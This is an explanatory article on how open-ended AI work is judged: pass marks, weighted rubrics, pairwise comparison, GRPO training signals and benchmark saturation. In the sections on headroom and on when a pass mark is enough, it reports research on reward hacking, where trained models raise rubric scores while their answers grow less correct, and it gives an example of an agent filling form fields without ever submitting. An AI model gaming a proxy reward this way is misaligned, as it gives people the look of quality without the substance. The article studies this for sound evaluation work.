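# Graded Rubrics and Comparative Judging as Success Criteria for Open-Ended AI Tasks

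## Three ways to say what counts as success

Anyone who gives a task to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or uses the task to train or test one, needs a success criterion, which is a rule for judging the result. For some tasks the rule is easy to state, because a sum is right or wrong and a program passes or fails its tests. But people now also give AI systems a lot of open-ended work, such as reports, business plans and medical advice, where many results would be acceptable and some would be much better than others. The simplest criterion for such work is a pass mark, also called a binary check, which is either met or not met. A pass mark doesn't reward a system for improving its work after meeting it. The two main replacements are rubrics, which award graded credit, and comparisons between pieces of work.

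### One report, judged three ways

Suppose a maker of home batteries is thinking of selling in Germany and asks an AI agent for a report on the market there. (An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser and a file editor, that works through many steps on its own.) The agent produces two drafts. Draft A cites five press releases, lists the main competitors with their market shares, and forecasts sales by extending last year's growth in a straight line. Draft B cites twelve sources, takes the size of the market from official registration data, and gives a forecast with its assumptions and a range of outcomes, but omits the competitors' market shares.

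The manufacturer might have set a pass mark of five sources and a forecast. Both drafts would pass, so the manufacturer would know that both include those basics but not which draft to use.

A rubric is a written list of statements about good work, called rubric items. A judge checks each item separately, and the items usually carry weights. A very short rubric for the market report could have three items: the report takes the market's size from a primary source (5 points), states the assumptions behind its forecast (3 points), and gives the main competitors' shares (2 points). Draft A earns 2 points out of 10 and draft B earns 8. The judge makes only yes-or-no decisions, and adding up the points produces a graded score. The score is fairly coarse, since these three items allow only seven different totals. A report that earns only the first item ties with one that earns only the other two.

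*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces rubrics to educational measurement and sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric yields a score on each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric consists of minimal yes-or-no statements like the three above. The survey treats the holistic kind as more of a precursor than a full rubric. A pass mark also fits this scheme. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single check against a known answer is mathematically a rubric with one item, and it places rubrics between such checks and preference rankings.

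In the third method, pairwise comparison, a judge reads drafts A and B side by side and decides which is better. The judge needs no list, and can take account of things that nobody thought to write down, such as that a straight-line forecast would mislead the manufacturer's board. The result is only relative, so B may beat A even when both are too poor to use. A system's win rate is the share of many such comparisons that it wins against a stated opponent. Statisticians can also turn the results into a rating on a relative scale, such as the Elo ratings of chess players.

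In practice, people mix the three. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides its rubric items into mandatory ones, which a report must meet to be adequate, and optional ones, which separate strong reports from sufficient ones. Its graded score therefore includes something like a pass mark. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, gives its judge a rubric to refer to while comparing two pieces of work.

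### Why there is no answer key, and who judges instead

To show what open-ended work lacks, Sharma and colleagues use a question from an older kind of test: which material has a band gap of 0.9 electronvolts and a certain density of crystal defects? The test's key has one answer, gallium nitride, and a program can check for it. The battery report has no such key. Two good analysts would choose different sources, divide the market differently and perhaps reach opposite recommendations, and both reports could be sound. Some of the facts will also have changed by next year. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search many sources and write up what they find, gives the same reason why research reports are hard to evaluate: they have no single gold-standard answer, and there are several valid perspectives on quality.

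Someone therefore has to judge, and the natural choice is an expert in the field. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations, had people who work in each occupation compare unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by other professionals. Each comparison took over an hour on average, yet two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Part of the disagreement may have arisen because the experts were often weighing structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. The disagreement also limits what we can expect of a cheaper judge.

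Users can judge too. The *Deep Research* survey describes a platform where people compare research reports side by side and give detailed feedback. The battery manufacturer knows better than any outside analyst what the report is for. But it may not be able to check the market figures easily, since a user who could might not have needed the report.

The third candidate is a model. A model trained to imitate the comparisons of Patwardhan and colleagues' experts agreed with those experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not treat the model as a full substitute. In *Joules-to-GDP*, three models that judged the same kind of work agreed with one another in 72% to 77% of comparisons. These figures measure only consistency between models, which can share mistakes, so they don't show that models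 judge better than experts.

The person or model that applies a rubric need not be the one that wrote it. People spent more than 2,800 hours writing all 2,593 items for Sharma and colleagues' 101 research tasks, and models then applied them. Gunjal and colleagues used models for both jobs. A strong model drafted 7 to 20 items for each question, guided by a reference answer, and a smaller model did the scoring. Models are attractive because they can make so many judgments. Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set has about 20,000 questions, and they sampled 16 answers to each, so one full pass requires some 320,000 judgments. A human judge would need more than 5,000 hours at a minute each.

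### Where a success criterion acts

The manufacturer is delegating work to an agent, which revises it after a judge examines it. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, describes one such loop. The user writes a rubric, and a second model, the grader, applies it in a separate context window, which keeps the agent's choices from influencing the verdict. The agent receives a list of the items that passed and failed and tries again, for up to three rounds by default and twenty at most. The loop ends early if the grader finds the rubric satisfied, so the rubric works as a pass mark with many parts.

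Anthropic also gives a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric vehicles as a worked example, which is similar to the battery report. The grader opens every cited web page, looks for the quoted words, checks that they support the claim, and scores the brief's coverage against a seven-item checklist. It catches a press release cited where the rubric required a company's annual filing, and the writing agent uses this feedback to find the right document, so the criterion helps improve the brief.

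Reinforcement learning changes the system itself. The model in training, called the policy, makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A judge or a program gives each rollout a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In one common approach, the policy writes several battery reports in answer to the same request, a judge scores them all, and the algorithm makes reports like those above the group's average more likely and reports like those below it less likely.

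*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version of this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for training a model on mathematics. Earlier practice relied on a second model, typically of about the same size as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

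$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Further terms in the method limit how far one update can move the policy and hold it near a reference model.

If four battery reports receive rubric scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation about 0.22, so their advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The advantages would be exactly the same if the scores were 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. The algorithm uses only each score's standing within the group, so it turns even pointwise scores, which a judge gives to each piece of work on its own, into a kind of comparison. A difference of one hundredth, which could easily be noise in the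 judge, may therefore push the policy as hard as a difference of two tenths. If all four reports receive the same score, the formula provides no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that when most scores in a group are equal, the advantages shrink toward zero and the group contributes little to training, however many of its rollouts were wrong.

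Gunjal and colleagues use rubric scores in this formula for medical and scientific questions. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that writes long research reports, and its rubrics change as the policy changes.

The remaining use of a success criterion is to evaluate finished systems, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. People use the resulting score to choose between systems or follow progress, not to change the work or the system. Sharma and colleagues found that the best of three commercial research agents earned 67.7% of the available rubric credit. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best model in their test, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with a professional's work. Both results date from autumn 2025, and newer models have since appeared. The two percentages can't meaningfully be subtracted from each other, because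 the first measures how fully an agent met a list of requirements and the second measures how often a model matched or beat a person.

### Headroom and validity

A success criterion has headroom if better work can still score higher. It has validity if a higher score means better work. For the battery report, "the market-size figure matches the official data" is a valid check with no headroom, because the score can't rise once the figure is correct. "One point for every source cited" has unlimited headroom but hardly any validity, because the agent can raise its score by adding sources that contribute nothing.

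*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of the validity of 56 benchmarks, screens for headroom by comparing the best model with the median model. If the gap between their scores is below 5% of the possible range, it classes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the benchmark no longer separates good work from better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the top models must be statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score anyone has observed. If they are indistinguishable but well below that score, it classes the benchmark as stagnated instead. It adds that reaching human level doesn't prove saturation, since models at that level may still differ measurably.

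One advantage of comparison is that it leaves room to measure further improvement. Patwardhan and colleagues list "no 'upper limit'" among the merits of win rate, because they can replace the human professional's work with that of stronger and stronger models, but against an opponent who never changes, a win rate stops at 100%. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which uses pairwise comparisons as the reward in training, makes a related case against pointwise rubric scores, arguing that they limit how finely a judge can discriminate. Neither argument shows that comparison is a valid measure of success. In the GDPval comparisons, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, and a win alone doesn't show which of these the judge rewarded.

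The distinction is more serious during training, because the policy adapts to whatever earns reward. The score that training optimises is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality people want. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rubric scores are still proxies despite their added structure, and their experiments on medical and scientific questions support this. Even when they trained with a strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that saw no rubric preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. All the judges were models, so this doesn't prove that the answers got worse, but it does show that the rubric score rose while another reasonable measure of quality fell. That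 pattern leads researchers to suspect reward hacking, in which a model raises its proxy reward without improving the quality the reward stands for.

A fault like this does more damage when the score has headroom. Once every attempt meets a badly chosen pass mark, the mark stops influencing the policy and does no further damage, whereas a graded score keeps pushing the policy in the wrong direction. If the manufacturer's rubric gave a point for each competitor named, training would keep lengthening the list well after the extra names had stopped helping anyone decide whether to sell batteries in Germany.

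## How a pass mark stops improvement

Even a well-chosen pass mark stops driving improvement once every attempt meets it. An agent loop then ends, a training run loses its training signal, and a benchmark no longer separates the best systems.

### The loop ends

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes /goal, a command that keeps the company's coding agent, Claude Code, working until a condition typed by the user holds. The condition might be that all the tests in a folder pass. After each turn of work, a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation, then returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. "Not yet met" starts another turn, and Claude uses the reason as guidance. "Met" clears the goal. "Impossible" also clears the goal, and Claude Code records a failure.

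The second model decides when the work is finished, so that the model doing the work doesn't judge itself. But it can't run commands or open files, so it sees only what Claude has put into the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose a measurable end state and say how Claude should prove it has been reached. The suggested uses include working through a list of reported bugs until none remain, and splitting a large file into modules until each is under a size budget. Such conditions are easy to check because they are either met or not. If the budget is 300 lines, a module of 290 lines satisfies it as well as one of 120. The goal is met once every module is under 300 lines, even if an experienced programmer would say the file was split in the wrong places.

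Claude can do better work than the condition requires, either because of habits it acquired in training or because the user's other instructions ask for it. But the better work doesn't change the verdict, and the reasons given after a failed check cover only what is still missing.

A rubric doesn't change this if the loop only checks whether every item passed. The documentation for Outcomes, Anthropic's rubric-and-grader loop, includes a sample rubric for a discounted cash flow model, a spreadsheet that values a company from forecasts of the cash it will generate. The rubric's twelve items include revenue projections for at least five years, a sensitivity analysis, and a long-run growth rate no higher than the economy's. The grader returns a verdict on each item, but what happens next depends only on whether all twelve passed. If they did, the result is "satisfied" and the session goes idle.

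The list of failed items guides the agent up to the pass mark, but the rubric gives no guidance beyond it. A spreadsheet with a perfunctory sensitivity table ends the loop just as one that tests every assumption behind the valuation does. In a sample message in the documentation, the grader's first evaluation reports all twelve items met. An agent in that position would make no revisions, however many rounds the user had allowed. Adding the twelve verdicts into a score would preserve more information, but that score also has a maximum.

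### Unanimous groups teach nothing

In training, a pass mark provides no learning signal when all the reports in a group pass or all fail. Suppose a policy writes eight battery reports in answer to one request, and each report earns 1 if it meets the pass mark and 0 if it doesn't. If all eight pass, the average is 1, so the numerator of the GRPO formula is 1 − 1 = 0 for every report. If all eight fail, the numerator is 0 − 0 = 0. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, and every advantage is exactly zero. Other terms in the training objective, such as the one that keeps the policy near a reference model, may still change the policy, but they carry no information about the quality of the reports.

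How often this happens depends on how good the policy already is. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *N* attempts pass with probability *p*^N and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^N. The chance of a mixed group, the only kind that teaches anything, is therefore

$$S_N(p) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

With groups of eight attempts, a policy that passes half the time gets a mixed group with probability 0.99. At a pass rate of 95% the probability is 0.34, and at 99% it is 0.08, so only about one group in thirteen still contributes. With 64 attempts per task, a policy that passes 99% of the time would get a mixed group nearly half the time, but it would have to write eight times as many reports.

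*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as one of four measures of how much a model can learn from a group of attempts. All four peak when half the attempts pass. The simplest of the others counts the pairs of one success and one failure. A group of eight with four successes has 16 such pairs, a group with seven successes has 7, and a unanimous group has none.

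GRPO computes an attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of about 0.38 and the single failure about −2.65. The squared advantages in a mixed group of eight always add up to eight, so mixed groups become rarer as the policy improves, but each one still has as strong an effect as before. Zhu and colleagues train without the division, so in their runs a group with a lopsided split also has a weaker effect.

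When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in the ordinary way, 51.3% of its groups of eight were unanimous, even though they had already removed the problems that the same model could solve at least 75% of the time. This figure includes groups in which every attempt failed, so only part of it reflects problems where the policy already met the pass mark on every attempt.

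Their remedy keeps the pass mark but changes where the policy starts. If six or seven of eight attempts at a problem passed, the policy continues from the opening of a failed attempt. If only one or two passed, it continues from the opening of a successful one. Of the groups restarted this way, 26.8% were unanimous. Training on the mathematics problems converged after 110 steps instead of 211. Restarting only the hard problems took 186 steps, which suggests that much of the gain came from making nearly mastered problems difficult again.

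Zhu and colleagues also trained larger models to repair software, where an attempt passes if the repaired program passes its tests. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model with 14 billion parameters reached the ordinary run's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and its own best score was 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary run. They averaged eight evaluations of each saved model but give no estimates across independent training runs, so the evidence for the time saving is stronger than the evidence for the small gain in the best score. Both results concern passing more often, and a clean repair still earns as much as a clumsy one that passes the same tests.

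### A flat curve has two explanations

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of runs on one or a few GPUs, distinguishes two reasons why the average reward rises and then levels off during training. The first is saturation, where training has brought the model close to the best it can do on the task. The second is collapse, where the model could still improve, but the answers within each group all get the same score, so the reward no longer gives training a direction.

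Verma's example of saturation is a training run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that each have one correct numerical answer. A 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 81.7% to 93.0% in 50 steps and to 94.6% in 100, then stayed between 94.5% and 94.9% until step 250. Verma concludes that the run should have ended earlier.

The other example nearly led to the opposite mistake. A 32-billion-parameter model was training on hard competition mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward. In about 70% of its steps, every attempt in every group was wrong, so the reward was zero and the loss was exactly zero. Verma had drafted an order to stop the run before noticing that the average reward in the remaining steps was 0.48 and that the model was learning from them.

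To tell the two states apart, Verma recommends logging the share of groups whose attempts all score the same. If most groups are unanimous, the run has collapsed, and if groups still vary while the average sits near a ceiling, it has saturated. However, a healthy run near its ceiling would look collapsed under this test. By the formula for mixed groups, a policy that passes 95% of its attempts on every problem produces unanimous groups of eight about two thirds of the time, and more often if the same average comes from a mixture of easy and hard problems. Verma also advises logging the all-right and all-wrong groups separately, which is more informative. If most groups are all wrong, the pass mark is too hard for the policy to reach, and if most are all right, it has become too easy.

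Neither count shows whether better work is possible. No answer to a word problem is better than the correct number, so a long run of all-correct groups means the job is nearly done. But if eight battery reports all cite five sources and contain a forecast, the log would look the same, even though some of the forecasts may be far better than others.

### What a threshold throws away

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on a task where quality can be computed exactly. A network draws a box around the object in a photograph. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the box shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A box of the right size and shape scores 0.5 if it is too far to one side by a third of its width, 0.75 if it is off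 by a seventh, and 0.9 if it is off by a nineteenth.

They trained one network on the continuous score, a second on a reward of 1 for any box scoring above 0.5 and 0 for the rest, and a third with the cutoff raised to 0.75. They kept the other settings the same. TailRL, their training method for continuous scores, is identical to the method they used for the binary rewards when a reward takes only the values 0 and 1, so the comparison isolates the effect of the cutoff quite well. The table gives the share of unseen photographs on which each network's box exceeded each of three levels of overlap.

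| Reward in training | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at 0.5 | about 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Pass mark at 0.75 | about 0.78 | about 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Continuous score | about 0.78 | about 0.63 | about 0.39 |

The three networks looked equally good when tested only at 0.5. But of the boxes that cleared 0.5, half of those from the continuously trained network also cleared 0.9, compared with about one in forty from the network trained with the lower mark. Ramasubramanian and colleagues tried up to 1,024 attempts per photograph during training, but this didn't close the gap. The networks with binary rewards levelled off, while the continuously trained one kept improving on the stricter tests. A reward with its cut at 0.5 is the same for a box that scores 0.51 as for one that scores 0.99, so extra samples can't recover the difference between them.

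In the middle row, training with a pass mark of 0.75 did not hurt results on the easy test and matched training on the continuous score at the 0.75 level. Some of the benefit carried over to 0.9, but results there still fell well short. Raising the mark to a perfect 1 wouldn't solve the problem, because exact success may be so rare, or even impossible, that nearly every group fails.

A graded score avoids the choice because it is equivalent to a whole family of pass marks, one at every level τ between 0 and 1. For a score *r* in that range,

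$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 \Pr(r > \tau)\, d\tau$$

The average score equals the area under a curve that shows the policy's chance of clearing each mark. Once the policy always clears the marks below 0.5, the area over those marks can't grow, but the area over higher marks can. TailRL averages the logarithms of these chances instead of the chances themselves, which gives more weight to marks the policy rarely clears. Raising a chance from 1% to 2% then counts as much as raising another from 50% to 100%.

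The experiment probably shows the loss at its largest. IoU accurately measures the quality the researchers wanted, whereas a judge's graded score for a battery report is noisy, and the difference between 0.70 and 0.71 may mean nothing. A threshold on a noisy score discards less information because the differences above the threshold contained less to begin with. The network was also a small image model with four outputs, which is very different from an agent that writes reports.

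### Benchmarks that no longer separate the leaders

A benchmark usually adds up many small pass marks, one for each question, and it stops ranking the best systems when they all pass nearly the same questions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* looked for this in 60 text benchmarks. For each one it takes the gap between the best and the fifth-best model, divides it by the gap's standard error to get a ratio *R*, and computes an index of saturation

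$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), including 14 with very high saturation (at least 0.9).

These counts depend heavily on how the study estimates noise. For example, the best and fifth-best models on a benchmark with 10,000 questions might score 92% and 90%. To keep huge test sets from dominating the results, the study replaces the number of questions with its square root, here 100. The standard error is then about 4 percentage points and the index is 0.78, which counts as high. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the index practically zero. When the researchers changed how they treated test size, only 18% to 23% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks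 remained similar. The comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

A high index can also reflect stagnation, with the leading models clustered at a low score. Faulty grading can hold scores down regardless of what the models can do. The study cites OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that reject working solutions.

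Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% for those more than five years old and 42.9% for those released in the past two years, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than the 28 with closed ones, such as multiple choice. "Open-ended" here means only that the model writes out its answer. A marker can still score that answer as right or wrong, so an open format doesn't by itself leave room for higher scores. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference either, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence.

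### When a pass mark is enough

A pass mark stops improvement on a single piece of work once it passes. Over many attempts, though, a binary reward keeps favouring success until every attempt passes. In the box experiment, for example, the network trained with a pass mark of 0.5 did as well on the 0.5 test as the network trained on the full score.

Reliability of this kind can be worth more than polish. If an agent has to complete twenty steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, it finishes the whole task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. Training provides little signal for improving from 95% to 99%, since few groups of attempts still contain both passes and failures, but the signal that remains still favors reliability.

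Some tasks also leave nothing to improve after a pass. A company that moves its software to a new interface needs every part to compile and every test to pass, and once they do, further turns would only cost money. The same goes for a form that someone must submit. Verma considers binary rewards suitable when the task is truly pass or fail and the model already succeeds sometimes, and warns against careless partial credit. A policy that earns points for each field it fills in can learn to keep filling in fields without ever submitting the form. In one of Verma's own runs, a search agent's partial-credit score held at 0.50 while its share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* also points out that saturation on a valid benchmark may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

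The obvious fix for work that has better and worse versions is to raise the pass mark. Both of Anthropic's loops allow this, since a user can set a new goal in Claude Code or start a new outcome in a session that keeps the history of the last one. The new mark restores the agent's incentive to improve the work, but only until the agent meets it. If a manufacturer raises the requirement for its battery report from five sources to ten, it will get a report with ten sources. The user then has to notice that the agent has met the mark, work out what would make the result better still, and write that down.

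In training, the pass mark could move automatically. If it were always set at the median of the current group's scores, about half of the attempts would pass, however much the policy improved. The four measures of Zhu and colleagues peak at that pass rate. But finding the median requires either a graded score or a judge who can tell which of two reports is better, not just a pass or fail verdict on each report.

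## How a rubric turns judgments into a score, and where the score runs out

Computing a score from a rubric's items is simple, but it requires choices about weights and faults that can change which of two reports scores higher.

### From items to a number

The rubric for the battery report gave 5 points for a primary source on market size, 3 for stated assumptions and 2 for competitors' shares. Suppose the manufacturer adds a fault with a weight of −4, which applies if the report cites a source that doesn't support its claim. Draft C uses a primary source and gives the competitors' shares, and its citations all support its claims, but it doesn't state its assumptions. Draft D meets all three items, but one of its citations doesn't support the claim.

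To keep the score between 0 and 1, Gunjal and colleagues phrase each fault positively. The fourth item becomes "every citation supports its claim", with a weight of 4. The score of report *y* on *k* items is then

$$r(y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of item *j*, and *c*ⱼ(*y*) is 1 if the report meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The four weights add up to 14. Draft C earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 points and scores 11/14 = 0.79. Draft D earns 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 points and scores 10/14 = 0.71.

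*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different convention, in which a fault keeps its negative weight and only the positive weights count in the denominator. Draft C then scores 7/10 = 0.70 and draft D scores 6/10 = 0.60. The two conventions always rank reports on the same request in the same order and give the same advantages in GRPO, but they score an empty report differently. An empty report contains no bad citations, so it scores 4/14 = 0.29 under the first convention and 0 under the second. Under the second, a report can also score below zero. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has negative items for harmful content, and one of the search agents in the *DR Tulu* comparison scored −13.0 on it.

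Draft C beats draft D only because the rubric gives a bad citation more weight than missing assumptions. If the citation fault weighed 2 instead of 4, draft D would lead by 0.83 to 0.75. Many people would find it hard to say whether the right number is 2 or 4, but they could say which draft they prefer. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses such preferences to narrow down the weights. It starts with every set of weights that adds up to 1 and gives each item at least 0.01, then rules out the sets that contradict an evaluator's choices in one to eight comparisons. If the manufacturer prefers draft C, that shows only that the citation fault weighs more than the assumptions item. If no set of weights survives, a weighted sum can't reproduce the evaluator's judgments. The study found that weights inferred this way still need checking against further judgments.

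Weights mattered less in one training experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, who trained models with different versions of a rubric and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The model trained with the full rubric scored 37.2%, and removing the items that described faults left the score unchanged. Removing the labels that ranked items by importance gave 38.8%, while keeping only the essential items gave 34.9%. The range of items therefore seems to have helped more than the weighting, though the differences are small and appear to come from single runs. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the fault items made no difference because a model wrote them, and models are poor at anticipating which errors will be common or serious.

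An item can also have graded levels. The judge in *DR Tulu* awards 0, 0.5 or 1 for each item. Using those levels for the original three items would raise the number of possible totals from 7 to 19. If draft C gave the shares of only some competitors, the judge could award half credit, and the draft would drop to 10 points and tie with draft D. However, the judge's decision is harder because each item has two boundaries to place instead of one, and the item's author has to explain what half credit means.

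### Adding up the items or judging the whole

A weighted sum treats the items as independent. If a battery report takes its market size from the wrong country, the assumptions behind its forecast are worth little, yet the report still gets 3 points for stating them. Gunjal and colleagues therefore compare the sum with a second method, in which the judge reads all the items, with labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gives the whole answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then discount a point that another error has undermined. But the judge's weighting is hidden, so nobody can recompute the rating as they could a sum.

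They used both methods to produce rewards for a 7-billion-parameter model, trained separately on their medical and science questions. For comparison, they also trained models on three simpler rewards: a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric, a rating based on comparison with a reference answer, and a score based on the same generic items for every question, such as "the response is concise".

The medical models were tested on HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 rubric items for the benchmark, nearly ten per conversation, and a model judge applies them. The benchmark gives an overall score and separate scores on five aspects of the response. The science models were tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

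Using the rubric to give a single overall rating worked best. It beat rating without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26% would count as 30%. Its advantage over ratings based on a reference answer was small. The generic list did worse than rubrics written for each question.

That last result could mean that the judge benefits mainly from being told what a correct answer contains, whether in a rubric or a reference answer. A smaller experiment on HealthBench partly supports this. Ratings without a rubric led to a score of 23.9%, and ratings against a reference answer led to 31.7%. A rubric that a model wrote without seeing the reference answer led to about the same score, 32.0%. A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer led to 35.9%, so breaking the answer into items seems to have helped further.

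HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it also scores answers with rubrics. In the main experiment, the same small model judged answers in both training and testing, so a policy that learned what that judge scores highly would also have gained on the test, even if its answers were no better. GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems because it has an answer key, and the gain there was much smaller.

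Gunjal and colleagues also tested the judges directly, pairing an answer that practitioners had approved with an altered version meant to be worse for each of about 3,000 HealthBench prompts. Judges of every size were more likely to score the approved answer higher with the rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most. This makes rubrics attractive for training, which needs a judge that uses little compute.

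### What makes an item usable

"The report uses good sources and gives a sound forecast" is a bad rubric item for a report on the German battery market. A report can do one without the other, judges can disagree about what "good" and "sound" mean, and a judge who doesn't know the market can't check either. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instruct the model that writes their rubrics to make each item cover one thing, describe something the judge can observe, and contain the facts needed to check it. In their example, "mentions the capital city of Canada" becomes "mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa".

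For the battery report, an item might give the official number of home batteries installed last year and require the report's number to be within 5% of it. The rubric writer has to look up the official number, so a good rubric can take a lot of research. The instructions also warn against penalizing the same error twice, and recommend items that a model fails about half the time, which is also the rate at which a model learns most from pass-or-fail marks.

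Graders can disagree even on an item that seems concrete. *DistressBench*, a benchmark by Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), tests how models respond to simulated users in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. The clinicians who checked its scoring agreed least, at 75.1%, on whether a reply had identified the crisis. The items didn't specify whether the reply had to name the user's distress or could show recognition of it in other ways, so two clinicians could each apply a different reading consistently and still disagree.

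The benchmark also records in detail what experts change when a model drafts the rubric. A clinician wrote the user's messages and some clinical notes, a small model drafted a rubric from the notes, and the clinician revised it. Every draft had exactly seven items, weighted 1 to 7 in some order. Of 4,613 drafted items, clinicians kept only 531 word for word, and they added 1,731 of their own. The drafts clearly weren't what the clinicians wanted, but Rein and colleagues didn't test whether the revised rubrics lead to better models. The drafting also influenced the final rubrics. The prompt gave the model a fixed list of seven topics, so every draft included an item on safety disclaimers whether or not a clinician would have thought of one.

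Training experiments have produced mixed results on whether expert rubrics are better than model-written ones. Rezaei and colleagues found that a model trained on human-written rubrics beat one trained on model-written rubrics on seven of nine measures. On AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers with those of a fixed opponent, the first model had a win rate of 46.4% and the second 39.5%. Gunjal and colleagues found almost no difference on HealthBench, where a model trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, slightly less than one trained on rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. Rubrics that the model wrote without reference answers did worse than the physicians'.

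*DR Tulu* found a similar benefit from giving the rubric writer more information. Its starting model averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks with long answers. Training with one generic rubric for all questions left the average at 54.8, rubrics that a model wrote from memory raised it to 55.6, and those written after a web search raised it to 56.7. These gaps are small, but both studies suggest that a rubric writer's knowledge of the question may matter more than whether the writer is a person.

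### Partial credit where agents mostly fail

On tasks that agents rarely complete, a rubric still gives information about performance when a pass mark gives almost none. Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) used both to grade the same work in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*. The agents received raw data on gene activity at different places in a tissue and had to recover a specific scientific conclusion from it.

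In one task on lung tumours in mice, the agent had to work out which patterns of gene activity mark the parts of the original tumour most closely related to its distant metastases. A program checked the final answer against a fixed vocabulary and passed or failed it. The rubric covered decisions along the way, such as tracing the metastases through inherited DNA edits instead of assuming that cells with similar gene activity are related. Four model judges then scored each attempt with the rubric.

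Of 792 attempts, 47 (5.9%) passed. Of the 770 attempts with valid scores from all four judges, 725 (94.2%) earned some rubric credit. If every attempt had a 5.9% chance of passing, all eight attempts in a GRPO group would fail 61% of the time, but their rubric scores would usually still differ.

Rubric scores roughly matched the pass/fail results. Passing attempts averaged 72.2% on the rubric, compared with 45.8% for failing ones. A randomly chosen passing attempt outscored a randomly chosen failing one 79% of the time. Of the top-scoring tenth of attempts, 34.2% passed. In the middle of the range, though, a higher rubric score didn't reliably mean a higher pass rate, so a rise in score from 45% to 55% may mean very little.

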